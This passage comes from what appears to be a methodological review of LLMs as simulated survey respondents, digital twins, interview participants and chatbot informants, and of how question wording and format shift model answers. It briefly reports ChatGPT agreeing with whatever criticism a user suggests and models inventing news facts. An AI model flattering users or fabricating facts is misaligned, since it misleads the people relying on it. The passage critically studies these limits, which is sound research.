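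Cui and colleagues also had less success with socially sensitive topics, and *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Its system predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78 percent accuracy but struggled with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Post-training may be partly responsible, because developers train models not to express the prejudices that some of these experiments measure. Memorisation may have raised the overall accuracy, because the experiments came from well-known economics publications.

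### Models trained on experiments

Researchers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on a particular kind of data. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies outside that data, the fine-tuned model's predicted distributions of answers were 26 percent closer to the human distributions than the original model's. They were also 13 percent better than GPT-4o's, although the fine-tuned model had only 14 billion parameters. These gains are relative, so the remaining error may still be too large for a given purpose.

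Binz and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious claim of this kind. They fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama model on data from psychology experiments and wrote that the result, Centaur, can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in natural language. As Hullman and colleagues explain, the main test measured the probability Centaur gave to the choice each person actually made, for participants and experiments left out of the fine-tuning.

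*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that the claim soon drew methodological criticism and that researchers disagree about exactly what such models predict. Participants in psychology experiments often make dozens of similar choices in a row. A model given the first twenty choices may predict the next one by continuing the pattern, for instance if the person always picks the option on the left. Simulating the experiment from the start is harder because the model has to build on its own earlier choices, including the mistaken ones. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur by having it simulate experiments from the start.

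Centaur succeeded on psychology tasks, but Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found its performance unsatisfactory when they tried it as the basis for digital twins in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. They suggest that the older Llama model it is built on or their own formatting may explain this. Even so, the claim of "any experiment" seems too broad.

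### How accurate an 85 percent twin is

To build a digital twin, a researcher usually writes a prompt containing a long record of one person, such as an interview transcript or hundreds of survey answers, and then adds a new question. The twins all use the same model and differ only in their prompts.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. In a revised version, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, Park and colleagues report 83 percent for twins built from interviews, barely more than the 82 percent for twins built from survey answers, and 86 percent for twins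 built from both.

Hullman and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both describe a study by Toubia and colleagues (2025), which made digital twins of 2,058 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. The twins' accuracy was 72 percent and the people's own was 81.7 percent, which gives the twins a normalised accuracy of 88 percent (72 divided by 81.7).

The 85 percent from Park and colleagues is the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' consistency with themselves, so a twin that matched that consistency would score 100 percent. IBM's *Meet your AI twin* misreads the figure when it describes the twins as about as consistent as the participants were with themselves.

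Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100 percent. Suppose someone has no firm view on a yes-or-no question and says "yes" 70 percent of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of this person's answers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent. A twin that always says "yes" matches the first answer 70 percent of the time, and dividing 70 by 58 gives a normalised accuracy of 121 percent. Dividing by people's consistency inflates a twin's score by the largest factor on the questions people are least sure about.

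The lower end of the scale is misleading as well. Toubia and colleagues, and later Peng and colleagues, defined accuracy as 1 − d/R, where d is the average distance between a twin's answer and the person's, and R is the length of the scale. A twin that answers 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 when the person answers 6 scores 1 − 1/6, or 83 percent, without getting the answer right. In the study by Peng and colleagues, answers picked completely at random had an accuracy of 62.9 percent. Divided by the same 81.7 percent, that is a normalised accuracy of 77 percent for answers that contain no information about anyone. (The 81.7 percent comes from the same group of people but different questions, so the comparison is approximate.)

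A normalised accuracy of 85 percent means that a twin came fairly close to people's own consistency on one set of questions. Judging how much the twin captured about the individual also requires the score of a simple alternative on the same questions.

### Twins on new questions

Peng and colleagues ran 19 preregistered studies with people from the Toubia panel and their digital twins, on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods, hiring algorithms and sharing news. Many of the studies were new, whereas earlier tests of the twins had relied on well-known surveys and experiments that might have been in the models' training data. Each twin's prompt contained about 128,000 characters of its person's answers, which had taken people nearly two and a half hours to give.

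The twins' accuracy across the studies was 74.8 percent. Twins given only 14 demographic facts about each person did about as well, with no statistically significant difference. Adding the other 486 or so answers did improve the correlation between twins and people, which measures how well the twins' answers track differences between people. On a question about lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.11 with demographics alone to 0.56 with the full record, while accuracy rose only from 89 to 91 percent. But the average correlation over all 164 outcomes was only 0.20.

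The twins did poorly at estimating population averages. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying roughly ten people. Twins built from each person's full record estimated these averages no better than twins built from demographics alone. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so a researcher using them would represent some groups worse than others.

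The best argument for twins is that they need no answers to the new question. Peng and colleagues estimate that a standard machine-learning method would need to train on about 180 people's answers to that question to match the twins' correlation. Twins may be useful when a researcher has no data on the question yet and wants a rough idea of who will differ from whom. In the version that Science Advances published in September 2026, Peng and colleagues describe the twins as only modestly more accurate than the model with no personal information.

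A correlation of 0.20 looks far worse than the ones Park and colleagues reported, which IBM gives as 0.80 for personality tests and 0.66 for economic games. Part of the gap comes from how the correlations were calculated. Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people for each question, while Park and colleagues correlated answers across questions for each person. Suppose almost everyone agrees that exercise is healthy and denies exercising because others tell them to. If a model gives these answers for every person, its answers will correlate strongly with each person's across questions but won't distinguish between any two people.

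### Twins built from workplace interviews

This distinction matters for *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which used this kind of questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues had interviewed staff at American after-school programmes for 15 to 25 minutes about their work, stress and attitudes to physical activity. Nineteen of the staff had rated 15 statements about why they exercise, on a scale from 1 to 6. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rated the same statements in the role of each of these 19 people, with and without the person's interview transcript.

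The average correlations between the models' answers and the human ones ranged from 0.5 to 0.73. They were highest when the models had the interviews, but even a model given only the questionnaire and a description of the research reached at least 0.5. Much of the agreement must therefore have come from general patterns in how people answer such statements. Adding demographic details to the interview made little difference.

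Even with the interviews, the models had the usual problems. Their answers varied much less than the staff's, and on average they rated the staff's low-rated statements even lower and the high-rated ones even higher. The largest errors were on statements about feeling ashamed, restless or like a failure. This may be because people can describe their exercise habits to an interviewer for twenty minutes without mentioning such feelings. When Zhang and colleagues combined the answers into an overall score for how self-motivated each person was, the interviews brought only Claude's scores closer to the human ones. A sample of 19 people can't show much about which model is best, but much larger studies have also found that models' answers vary less than people's.

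As with the simulated Silicon Valley developers, the models' answers were closer to one another (correlations between 0.81 and 0.95) than to those of the real people.

### Verasight's four experiments

Polling firms have begun to sell or study simulated respondents called digital twins. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports four attempts by Verasight to make them work. Verasight's commercial interest in human surveys is relevant here too, and one author's polling business supplied the surveys for the fourth attempt. The report includes the full prompt and the error on every question for that attempt, so its results are easier to check than most commercial claims for or against simulated respondents.

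In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini answered for 1,500 real people using their demographics and party. Its estimate of Donald Trump's approval rating was only about four points off, even though it wrongly predicted approval for about 20 percent of the people who disapproved. Errors in the opposite direction must have offset much of this. On whether to limit local zoning rules to let developers build more homes, the model put the wrong side ahead and gave almost no "don't know" answers.

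For the second experiment, Verasight switched to GPT-5 and added each person's voting history and opinion of Trump's tariffs. The estimate of the congressional vote became more accurate, but the approval estimate became less accurate. The third experiment was the test on 52 mostly non-political questions, where the average error was 14.5 points.

The fourth was Verasight's attempt to build the strongest system it could. Verasight took the demographic profiles of 1,000 real people from census data and used statistical models based on about 15,000 earlier interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, past vote, finances and news habits. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to choose each answer to 16 political questions. These twins are less closely based on real individuals than those of Park and colleagues. Nobody interviewed the people in the census file, so Verasight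 could check only the totals and not the individual answers.

The average error was 6.6 points. It was 1.8 points for the congressional vote and 2.1 for Trump's approval, close to the chance error in a real poll of 1,000 people. But the error reached 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the American strikes on Venezuela, which took place after the model's training ended, and 11 points on a choice between tax cuts and social spending. The prompt also included expected rates of "don't know" answers, with a range of 18 to 35 percent for unfamiliar policies, so a realistic rate on those questions would partly reflect the researchers' expectations.

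Errors within parties were larger, at 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because the system made both parties look more evenly divided than they are. The Pew Research Center's twins tended to exaggerate differences between groups instead. Researchers therefore can't correct for such errors by assuming they are always in the same direction.

Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Combining GPT and Claude models made almost no difference, and adding current news to the prompts made most answers worse, because the simulated people all moved towards the national figures in the news summary. Having the model reason step by step about each person helped most, cutting the error from about 8 points to 6.7. Morris and colleagues think that fine-tuning on survey data could reduce it further. For questions about new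 events, though, this would require surveying real people first, which the simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

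## Open-ended interviews with simulated participants and chatbot informants

Surveys and most experiments give participants a fixed set of answers, so a researcher can score a simulated participant by counting how often it picks the right one. In a qualitative interview, there is no fixed set. The interviewer brings a guide with some open questions, lets the participant talk, and decides what to ask next after hearing the answer. A survey might record only that a delivery driver finds the app she works for unfair, but an interviewer can ask when it last felt unfair. The driver might then describe the evening the app suspended her account and nobody replied to her messages for two days, which would show that by "unfair" she means she has nobody to appeal to.

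*Can AI interview?* (2026) compares chat interviews led by an AI with ones led by a person. It notes that interviews yield accounts of lived experience that surveys cannot capture, but their cost usually keeps samples small, which makes it hard to generalise to a population. Simulated participants would remove most of that cost.

Many qualitative researchers also think the interviewer and participant create an interview together. Kapania and colleagues spoke to a researcher whose deaf participants could describe their difficulties in more or less detail depending on whether the researcher came across as a hearing person with little sign language or as someone who knew it. A different interviewer would have heard a different but equally valid account. Simulated interviews are therefore hard to score, because there is no single human transcript they should match. The main evidence comes from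 researchers who know a field well and can compare a model's answers with what people told them.

### Nineteen researchers repeat their own interviews

Kapania and colleagues collected such evidence from 19 researchers in the United States, most of them academics who study how people use technology. They asked each researcher to bring an anonymised transcript from a recent project and to spend 30 to 45 minutes interviewing GPT-4-turbo on the same subject. The prompt template set the topic and the participant to imagine, and included a request for "detailed, non-generic responses". The researchers wrote 44 prompts in total, most often specifying work history, location and age. The model's answers averaged 357 words.

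Most of the researchers were sceptical at first, and the model's first answers surprised them. One had interviewed older people about care homes, and the answers included the same complaint about having no say over routines and activities. Another said the answers matched her findings well and she could find no glaring factual errors. This made her wonder about her own sample, because she had often recruited people through social media and so may have missed those who are rarely online, as a model's training text does.

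The resemblance weakened over several turns. The answers were long and complete from the start, so the researchers did not need to build rapport or draw out a story, and one complained that he was getting detail without depth. Another compared two prompts about students admitted to an Ivy League university. When she described a low-income Latina from Texas who would be the first in her family to attend college, the answers focused on what the student's community lacked. Without that background, the model produced a student with plenty of resources and a supportive family, whose biggest problem was balancing schoolwork with deadlines. A researcher who wrote an extensive description found that the model mostly repeated it back to him.

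The researchers knew which answers came from a model when they made these comparisons, and they might have read the same words more generously in a human transcript. GPT-4-turbo is also several generations old, so it is unclear which of their objections would still apply to a better model.

### Six objections, and what a better model would change

Kapania and colleagues sort the objections into six categories. One is that the answers lack palpability, meaning the particular people, places, events and motives that make an account feel lived. In a study of gig work, the model's answer mentioned an "unsafe neighborhood" but lacked the detail the researcher needed to analyse who felt unsafe there and why. Real drivers told specific stories, such as one about a car breaking down on a Saturday evening. An artist told his interviewer that he gets his creative process going by taking mushrooms or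 smoking a lot of weed, and she doubted she could get a machine to say that.

A better model could supply any number of such details, and some of the researchers got them from GPT-4-turbo by changing the prompt. But a specific detail is valuable in an interview because it usually reflects something that happened. The story of the breakdown is evidence about drivers' lives because a car broke down, whereas a model can write the same story without any such event. The detail then only makes the rest of the answer easier to believe, so more palpable answers would make a simulated transcript more misleading to a reader who took it for testimony. A digital twin built from someone's interview can repeat real episodes, but only ones the researcher already has.

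The researchers also could not tell whose view they were getting. One researcher, who studies algorithmic management, noticed that a simulated worker listed benefits that managers believe in but workers seldom see. Another found that single answers merged what several of her participants had said separately, and called the result a "simulacrum of stories". A better model could probably keep to one point of view, but researchers could learn where that view comes from only if developers disclosed what is in their training text. They could then find out whether a simulated Uber driver draws on drivers' forums or on the company's testimonials.

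Better training could also reduce what Kapania and colleagues call erasure, in which a model omits or caricatures the views of less represented groups. When the topic involved Black history, for example, the model gave its characters stereotypically Black names. Some omissions are harder to fix. Occupational therapists told one researcher in their first interview that they try not to separate people with dementia from other residents, but by the fourth day they admitted that they often have to. A model trained on professional guidance will tend to give the first answer. A very capable model might predict that practice departs from the guidance, as it often does, but the researcher would still need to check with the therapists.

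Simulation also gives researchers a degree of control that they may not want. They can specify a participant's characteristics and rerun the prompt until the answer suits them. A better model would not prevent this, but researchers could reduce the risk by fixing the prompts and the number of runs in advance and reporting every answer.

The objection about consent and agency combines several complaints. Interviewees can reject a question's premise. When one researcher assumed that ride-hailing apps told drivers too little, some drivers replied that they had all the information they needed. The model tended to accept whatever a question implied, though developers could train it not to. People can also refuse to discuss a subject, whereas a model may discuss it anyway, using what others wrote for a different audience. Kapania and colleagues give the example of workers who share resistance tactics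 on Reddit and might then find those tactics exposed in a study they never agreed to join. Training a model only on text that people had agreed to share would resolve this complaint. Making the model more capable without changing its training text would not, and might expose more. The complaint applies equally to a researcher who quotes the forum without asking.

Finally, the researchers feared that simulated interviews would make qualitative work look like something a computer can do faster. Some of them already have to defend such work to sceptical reviewers. Kapania and colleagues relate these concerns to the surrogate effect, described in Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora's book *Surrogate Humanity*. Atanasoski and Vora argue that technologies presented as stand-ins for human workers conceal the human labour they depend on. On this view, using simulated participants in research displaces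 a community's own voice and hides the people who wrote and labelled the training data.

Improving the model would make this problem worse, because people are more likely to accept a convincing substitute. The objection applies only when simulated interviews replace real ones. A researcher who simulates ten interviews and then holds the twenty she had planned has not silenced anyone. But if a company simulates the interviews and cancels the real ones, the objection applies even if every simulated answer is accurate. Several of the 19 researchers had met participants who came because they wanted to be heard, and accurately predicting their answers does not give them that.

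### Rehearsing an interview

Using simulated participants to prepare for real ones avoids most of these objections. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a way to test experimental designs on simulations. It distinguishes simulated interview studies, where the model's answers are the findings, from rehearsals, where they are evidence about questions that people will answer later. Most of the researchers in the study by Kapania and colleagues thought that models could at best help with such preparation, especially when pilot participants are hard to find.

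*Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rehearsim, a system for rehearsing research interviews. A researcher enters the study's aims, the people it concerns and the draft questions. The system proposes five to eight subgroups, searches for published research on the ones the researcher selects, and writes participant profiles that link back to that research. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 answer the questions as these participants, and the system groups quotations from the answers into themes. The researcher can trace each theme to the answers behind it, and only the researcher can change the interview guide.

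Of the 21 qualitative researchers who tried Rehearsim, 17 changed their plans. Together they rewrote 11 questions and added 12. One was studying how students order food through DoorDash, and a simulated answer made her notice that her question assumed people know what they want before they open the app. Another had planned to interview AI users in general, but decided to include people with negative views after the system suggested a subgroup of AI avoiders. A third, interested in how people react when AI agents misbehave, added a question about accountability after noticing that no simulated participant had mentioned it.

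A rehearsal can be useful even when the simulated answers would be worthless as data, because none of these changes required the answers to be true. The DoorDash question, for example, contained an untested assumption regardless of how students actually order their food.

Simulated participants are a poor test of whether a question works, however, because they were so articulate and cooperative that they answered weak questions fully. One researcher said that their answers covered everything she wanted to hear, so she hardly wanted to follow up. Another, who interviews deaf and hard-of-hearing people, got little practice in rephrasing because the model's language was too advanced. Nine of the 21 researchers raised such concerns, which suggests that newer models still give the smooth answers that researchers disliked in GPT-4-turbo. Asking for less polished answers had a crude effect. One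 simulated participant told to be hesitant began every answer with "um". Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest deliberately building participants who give vague answers or misunderstand terms.

Knowing that the answers were synthetic changed how the researchers interpreted them. One dismissed a surprising theme because it came from an AI, although surprises in human interviews are often what is most worth pursuing. Others feared instead that themes from the rehearsal would shape what they noticed in real interviews. One thought that a researcher who first saw a theme in simulated answers might later take it to be recurring.

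The study doesn't show whether the revised guides were better. It had no comparison group, so an hour with a colleague might have prompted as many changes. The researchers' own impressions are also unreliable evidence. For each aspect of the guide, Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared whether the researcher's rating had changed with whether two coders found a revision. The ratings and the coding agreed in 52 percent of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.14, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In most of the mismatches, the researcher's rating had changed but the coders found no matching revision.

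A stronger test would try the old and new guides on real participants. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) describes a test of this kind for AI interviewers, which developers can also try on simulated participants. It ran five AI interviewers on three topics, first with simulated participants and then with 450 people, to see whether the simulated and human studies led to similar evaluations.

### Interviewing personas made from a survey

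In *Interviewing AI-Generated Personas*, Azem, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) treat simulated answers as qualitative data. Surveys show what people think but often not why, so the researchers propose turning survey data into personas that can be interviewed. They started with a survey of 8,140 people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa about social media and privacy. A program made one persona for each country and connected it to the survey data, so that a language model could look up relevant results before replying. The researchers then asked each persona 18 open-ended questions. They present the method as a complement to fieldwork, especially where human interviews are impractical.

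They rated the accuracy of the answers from 1 to 5 and reported 90.4 percent for facts and 94.4 percent for attitudes, which are the average ratings (4.52 and 4.72) divided by 5. Because the lowest possible rating is 1, a completely inaccurate persona would score 20 percent. On a scale that starts at zero, the results would be 88 and 93 percent, which are still high.

The more serious problem is that Azem and colleagues checked the answers against the same survey they had used to build the personas, so the scores measure how faithfully the system reports its own source. It still made mistakes. For example, the Tunisian persona gave the share of people who thought privacy laws were inadequate as about 55 percent, but the survey figure was 38 percent. Azem and colleagues did not score the personas against interviews with real people in these countries.

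Researchers also cannot use the survey to confirm the explanations that the interviews are supposed to add. The Iraqi persona's answer described feeling comfortable sharing opinions online, "with 61% of us agreeing on this", and explained why. A researcher can look up the 61 percent, but if the survey didn't ask for reasons, the explanation is the model's guess. With only one persona per country, no persona represents the 39 percent who did not agree.

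Azem and colleagues included three questions about things they had made up. All 16 personas said they knew nothing about an invented workshop and an invented report, but six gave an opinion on "SocialShield", a Facebook feature that does not exist. The researchers had asked what the personas thought of the feature rather than whether they had heard of it, and interviewers routinely ask for opinions.

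### Chatbots as informants

When a chatbot answers as an assistant rather than as a simulated participant, the researcher still has to decide what its answers are evidence of. Scholars who have published conversations with ChatGPT have decided this in very different ways.

In *A Sociological Conversation with ChatGPT about AI Ethics, Affect and Reflexivity*, Balmer (2023) discussed with ChatGPT how researchers might use it to produce knowledge. The dialogue is ironic and partly a parody, and Balmer offers it as a comment on language models and their significance for the humanities. As commentary, it does not depend on ChatGPT's statements being true, so nobody should cite them as findings about sociology or about how ChatGPT works.

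*Entrevistando um Robô* (Carneiro dos Santos, 2023) proposes that communication researchers use a skill they already have and interview language models to gather facts about how they operate, since companies reveal little about this. A companion article, *What I learned interviewing a robot* (2023), calls the method the Exploratory Interview for Assessing Functionalities. The researcher first asks what the system is and what it can and cannot do, then sets tasks to confirm those answers, and finally pushes the system beyond its stated limits. Five scores, each out of ten, summarise the result.

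Carneiro dos Santos interviewed ChatGPT in December 2022. It listed 18 possible uses for itself, and he tested 13 of them. He gave it 9 for transparency, writing structure and variety, and 7 for precision and how up to date it was. The precision score would have been lower for journalism alone, because ChatGPT invented figures and events when he asked for a news story about the present.

Carneiro dos Santos asked ChatGPT about its own workings, and his checks on its answers differ in strength. The transparency score compares those answers with the company's public documents. The company may have trained ChatGPT to repeat these documents, so agreement does not independently confirm the answers. He also relied on the premise that such models are trained to be right and, as far as he could see, not to deceive. The tasks did not depend on this premise, since the invented news story showed a limitation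 regardless of what ChatGPT said about its abilities.

In *ChatGPT as naïve but knowledgeably responsive research assistant*, Holliday (2026) asked ChatGPT for an ethnographic description of an Iranian woman seeing a British doctor about a cough. An ethnographic description is the kind of close account an anthropologist writes after watching an event. ChatGPT wrote that there was "a flicker of unease" beneath the woman's fluent English, and that in Iran she might have had tea and small talk before any questions about her health. Holliday had seen a doctor in Iran about a cough and found him no less direct than British doctors. He recognised ChatGPT's description as an Orientalist stereotype, meaning a Western image of the East as traditional, passive and exotic.

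One visit to one doctor is weak evidence about Iranian medicine, and Holliday concedes that the doctor may have been reacting to a Western patient. His evidence about ChatGPT is better. Earlier drafts had the patient missing her mother or husband, or coming from a system in which families make medical decisions together. The stereotype did not depend on the flowery prose, because the patient was still hesitant and unused to making decisions about her treatment when Holliday asked for the doctor's report in a dry professional style.

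Holliday then asked whether the report was Orientalist. ChatGPT agreed that it was, and after further questions it said that it had followed a "pre-shaped narrative" common in its mainly English-language training literature. This may well be true, but Holliday's question had already suggested the criticism, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user might have agreed just as readily with the opposite one. Holliday himself suspected that ChatGPT was mirroring his preoccupations.

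Another of Holliday's tests shows more clearly why such text cannot count as evidence about the people in it. He asked for an interview-based article in the style of his own work, which rejects the idea that a national culture fixes who someone is. ChatGPT produced Leila, a Moroccan in Italy who found national labels too heavy. When he asked for an article against his position, it produced Omar, a Jordanian in Germany whose values had not changed in more than a decade abroad. Because ChatGPT generated supporting interviews for both positions on request, the interviews give a researcher no reason to prefer either. When Holliday asked about the interview extracts, ChatGPT replied that they were entirely fictional.

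In a later article, *Working with ChatGPT*, Holliday (2026) asked ChatGPT in a new chat to describe an intercultural encounter at a British university. In its description, the British student joked and criticised, while the Chinese student smiled politely and quietly reviewed her notes. ChatGPT analysed the scene using two well-known theories that sort national cultures by traits such as directness. Its stated reason for starting with these theories was that they are the most commonly taught. When Holliday asked for a version based on the work of the linguist Suresh Canagarajah, who emphasises how people adapt to one another, most of the contrasts between the students disappeared. Holliday treats his own questions as part of the data, which is necessary because the description changed with what he asked for.

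He concludes that ChatGPT's descriptions represent dominant narratives about such people and not the people themselves. He is right that they don't represent the people, because ChatGPT observed nobody. The claim about dominant narratives is plausible but needs more evidence than a few conversations. Suppose a researcher ran the clinic prompt 200 times with an Iranian patient and 200 times with a British one, and the patient disliked direct questions in 150 of the first set and 20 of the second. That would show that the model associates disliking direct questions more with Iranian patients than with British ones. The association could come from post-training, so to trace it to public discourse the researcher would also have to find a similar contrast in a sample of published writing. Even then, the researcher would need evidence from actual patients to learn whether they dislike direct questions.

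### Chatbot answers from human participants

Researchers can also collect a model's answers without knowing it. In *Chatbots in Disguise*, Singh, Garofalo and colleagues (2025) describe a team at the research institute Data & Society that set out to interview Americans who use chatbots for their mental health. The participants spoke confidently and used terms such as "coping skills", but could not give specifics. When asked exactly how they used chatbots for emotional support, they said it was for their mental health. Some participants never turned their cameras on, some gave inconsistent demographic details, and the time of day visible on screen did not always match their stated location.

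About 25 minutes into one interview, the team told the participant that he would be paid regardless of his answers and asked him to be honest. He admitted that he did not use these tools much for mental health. He then explained that people like him qualify for well-paid studies by giving ChatGPT the recruitment notice, having it act as the kind of person the researchers want, and using it to work out the likely questions and rehearse the answers. He said some keep the script beside the screen and read it word for word.

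Singh and colleagues concluded that they had been listening to a ChatGPT script. They based this on one man's account and their own inference, and they don't report how many interviews were affected. None of the signs they describe is specific to chatbots. People who invent experiences without a chatbot are also vague, and a participant in a mental health study may have good reasons to keep the camera off.

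The most useful sign of deception was a lack of palpability. Someone with a prepared script can answer the expected questions but has no specific episode to describe when the interviewer asks for one. Asking for episodes is unlikely to work for long, since a participant could use a chatbot during the interview to produce a convincing one within seconds. Removing the reason to lie may work for longer. One participant told the truth once his payment no longer depended on fitting the study.

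Undisclosed chatbot answers are hard to spot partly because they suit the study so well. When a participant pastes a recruitment notice into ChatGPT and asks it to act as the person described, the notice becomes a persona prompt. Because the researchers wrote the notice, the simulated participant they interview reflects their own expectations.

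## How question wording, format and settings change the answers

Researchers can also influence a model's answers without meaning to, for example by listing "agree" before "disagree". To measure such effects, they ask the same question in different ways while keeping the model and the persona prompt the same. If the answers change, the model shows prompt sensitivity.

Suppose a researcher asks a model, answering as a remote worker, whether employers should be allowed to monitor staff who work from home. The researcher asks the question 100 times in each of four formats. The results below are invented.

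| Format | Agree | Disagree | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two options, "agree" listed first | 62 | 38 | – |
| Two options, "disagree" listed first | 44 | 56 | – |
| Three options, including "neither" | 21 | 27 | 52 |
| Free text, which the researcher sorts afterwards | 18 | 46 | 36 |

A researcher who used only the format with "agree" first could report that most remote workers accept monitoring, while one who used only free text could report that opponents outnumber supporters by more than two to one. Neither could detect this discrepancy from the usual margin of error, about 10 points either way for 62 percent of 100 runs, because it covers only the differences between runs in the same format.

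### Option order and labels

Multiple-choice questions usually give each option a letter, and a model may favour a letter or a place in the list regardless of the option's content. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured this by putting 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They shuffled the answers while leaving the letters in place. Over all possible orders, every answer appears next to the letter A equally often, so a model that responds only to content should choose A in 1/k of cases, where k is the number of options. A-bias is the actual share minus 1/k. For example, a model that picks A 90 percent of the time on two-option questions has an A-bias of 0.4. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in models with a few billion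 parameters or fewer.

A researcher can correct for the effect of answer order by averaging the answers over all the orders, or by randomising the order for each request. If a model answers "yes" in 90 percent of runs when "yes" comes first and in 20 percent when it comes second, the corrected figure is 55 percent.

After the correction, base models' answers were close to an even split on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, but on average they were still nearer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. The basic prompt did not describe a respondent, so the result doesn't show how well these models would have answered for a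 particular person.

If a model answers survey questions at random, some claims about whose opinions it reflects are doubtful. When 50 percent of one group and 90 percent of another support a policy, a model that answers at random will seem to represent the first group well. Santurkar and colleagues found that models represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that, in the same polls, these were the age and marital groups whose answers were furthest from an even split.

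The letters that label answer options seem to matter more than the options' positions. *GYROval* (2026) describes tests in which moving the letters around changed little, but removing them cut a measure of GPT-3.5's bias on a knowledge test from 5.5 to 1.0. Researchers who receive only text from a company's interface can't use this remedy and are limited to shuffling the options.

Models can favour the last answer option, so researchers cannot correct for order by assuming that models favour the top of the list. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) ran more than 167,000 simulated interviews with questions from the World Values Survey, and all nine models they tested chose the last option too often. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average answers of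 a small model, with 3.5 billion parameters, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the same as 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

Order effects are mostly much smaller in recent models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models change their answers under questioning, asked each question 33 times, 21 in one order and 12 in the other. All 33 answers were the same in 83 percent of question-model combinations, and the average pull towards the first option was 2 percentage points. In the follow-up questions, however, GPT-5-mini leaned towards the first-listed option by up to 16 points when it restated its answer openly, and towards the last-listed one by up to 23 points when it had to answer yes or no. Correcting for order bias in one format based on measurements from the other would therefore have shifted the results in the wrong direction.

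An order effect on single answers may also matter little when a researcher combines many of them. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which compares a model called JEV with language models, had JEV choose between pairs of statements. Reversing a pair changed the winner about 9 percent of the time, whereas repeating an identical request changed it only 1.4 percent of the time. Yet the overall scores calculated from all the comparisons in one order correlated at 0.98 with those from the reverse order. The order effect could therefore be acceptable in a study that ranks many statements, but not in one that reports the answer to a single question.

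### Forced choices and free text

Many studies of models' political views use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier studies had used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four. They tested ten models from 2023 without that instruction. Three of the four GPT versions never picked an option, and even the model that picked one most often didn't do so for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 of these invalid answers, 95 said that the model could not hold an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

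Röttger and colleagues tried to force models to answer with instructions of increasing severity, including the threat "or I will lose my job". GPT-3.5 mostly complied, the GPT-4 versions almost never did, and the Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction but not when the prompt added a threat. Ranking models by their forced answers would therefore compare models that had responded very differently to the instructions.

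The answers also depended on small differences in wording. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than asking how it "perceives" the statements, moved its position on the compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across ten such wordings, its answers to 23 of the 62 statements switched between agreement and disagreement. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

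Röttger and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to give their opinions in free text, such as a blog post, and to take a clear stance. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under most wordings in multiple choice but disagreed under most wordings in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement in multiple choice to agreement in free text on any statement. Multiple choice may encourage agreement, or a request for a blog post may encourage criticism. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it changed the task along with the format.

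Free-text answers are not necessarily a better measure of any underlying views a model has than answers in other formats. Röttger and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the format that matches the use they are worried about and limit their conclusions to that use. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a model slants the essays it writes for students should have it write essays.

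Some newer models still give different answers in different formats. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three open models the same questions as multiple choice, agreement scales and free-text questions. In one item, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is scared of failing. When asked who is bad at maths, Gemma chose "undetermined" in multiple choice, wrote "The boy" in free text, and strongly disagreed on the agreement scale that the boy was bad at maths.

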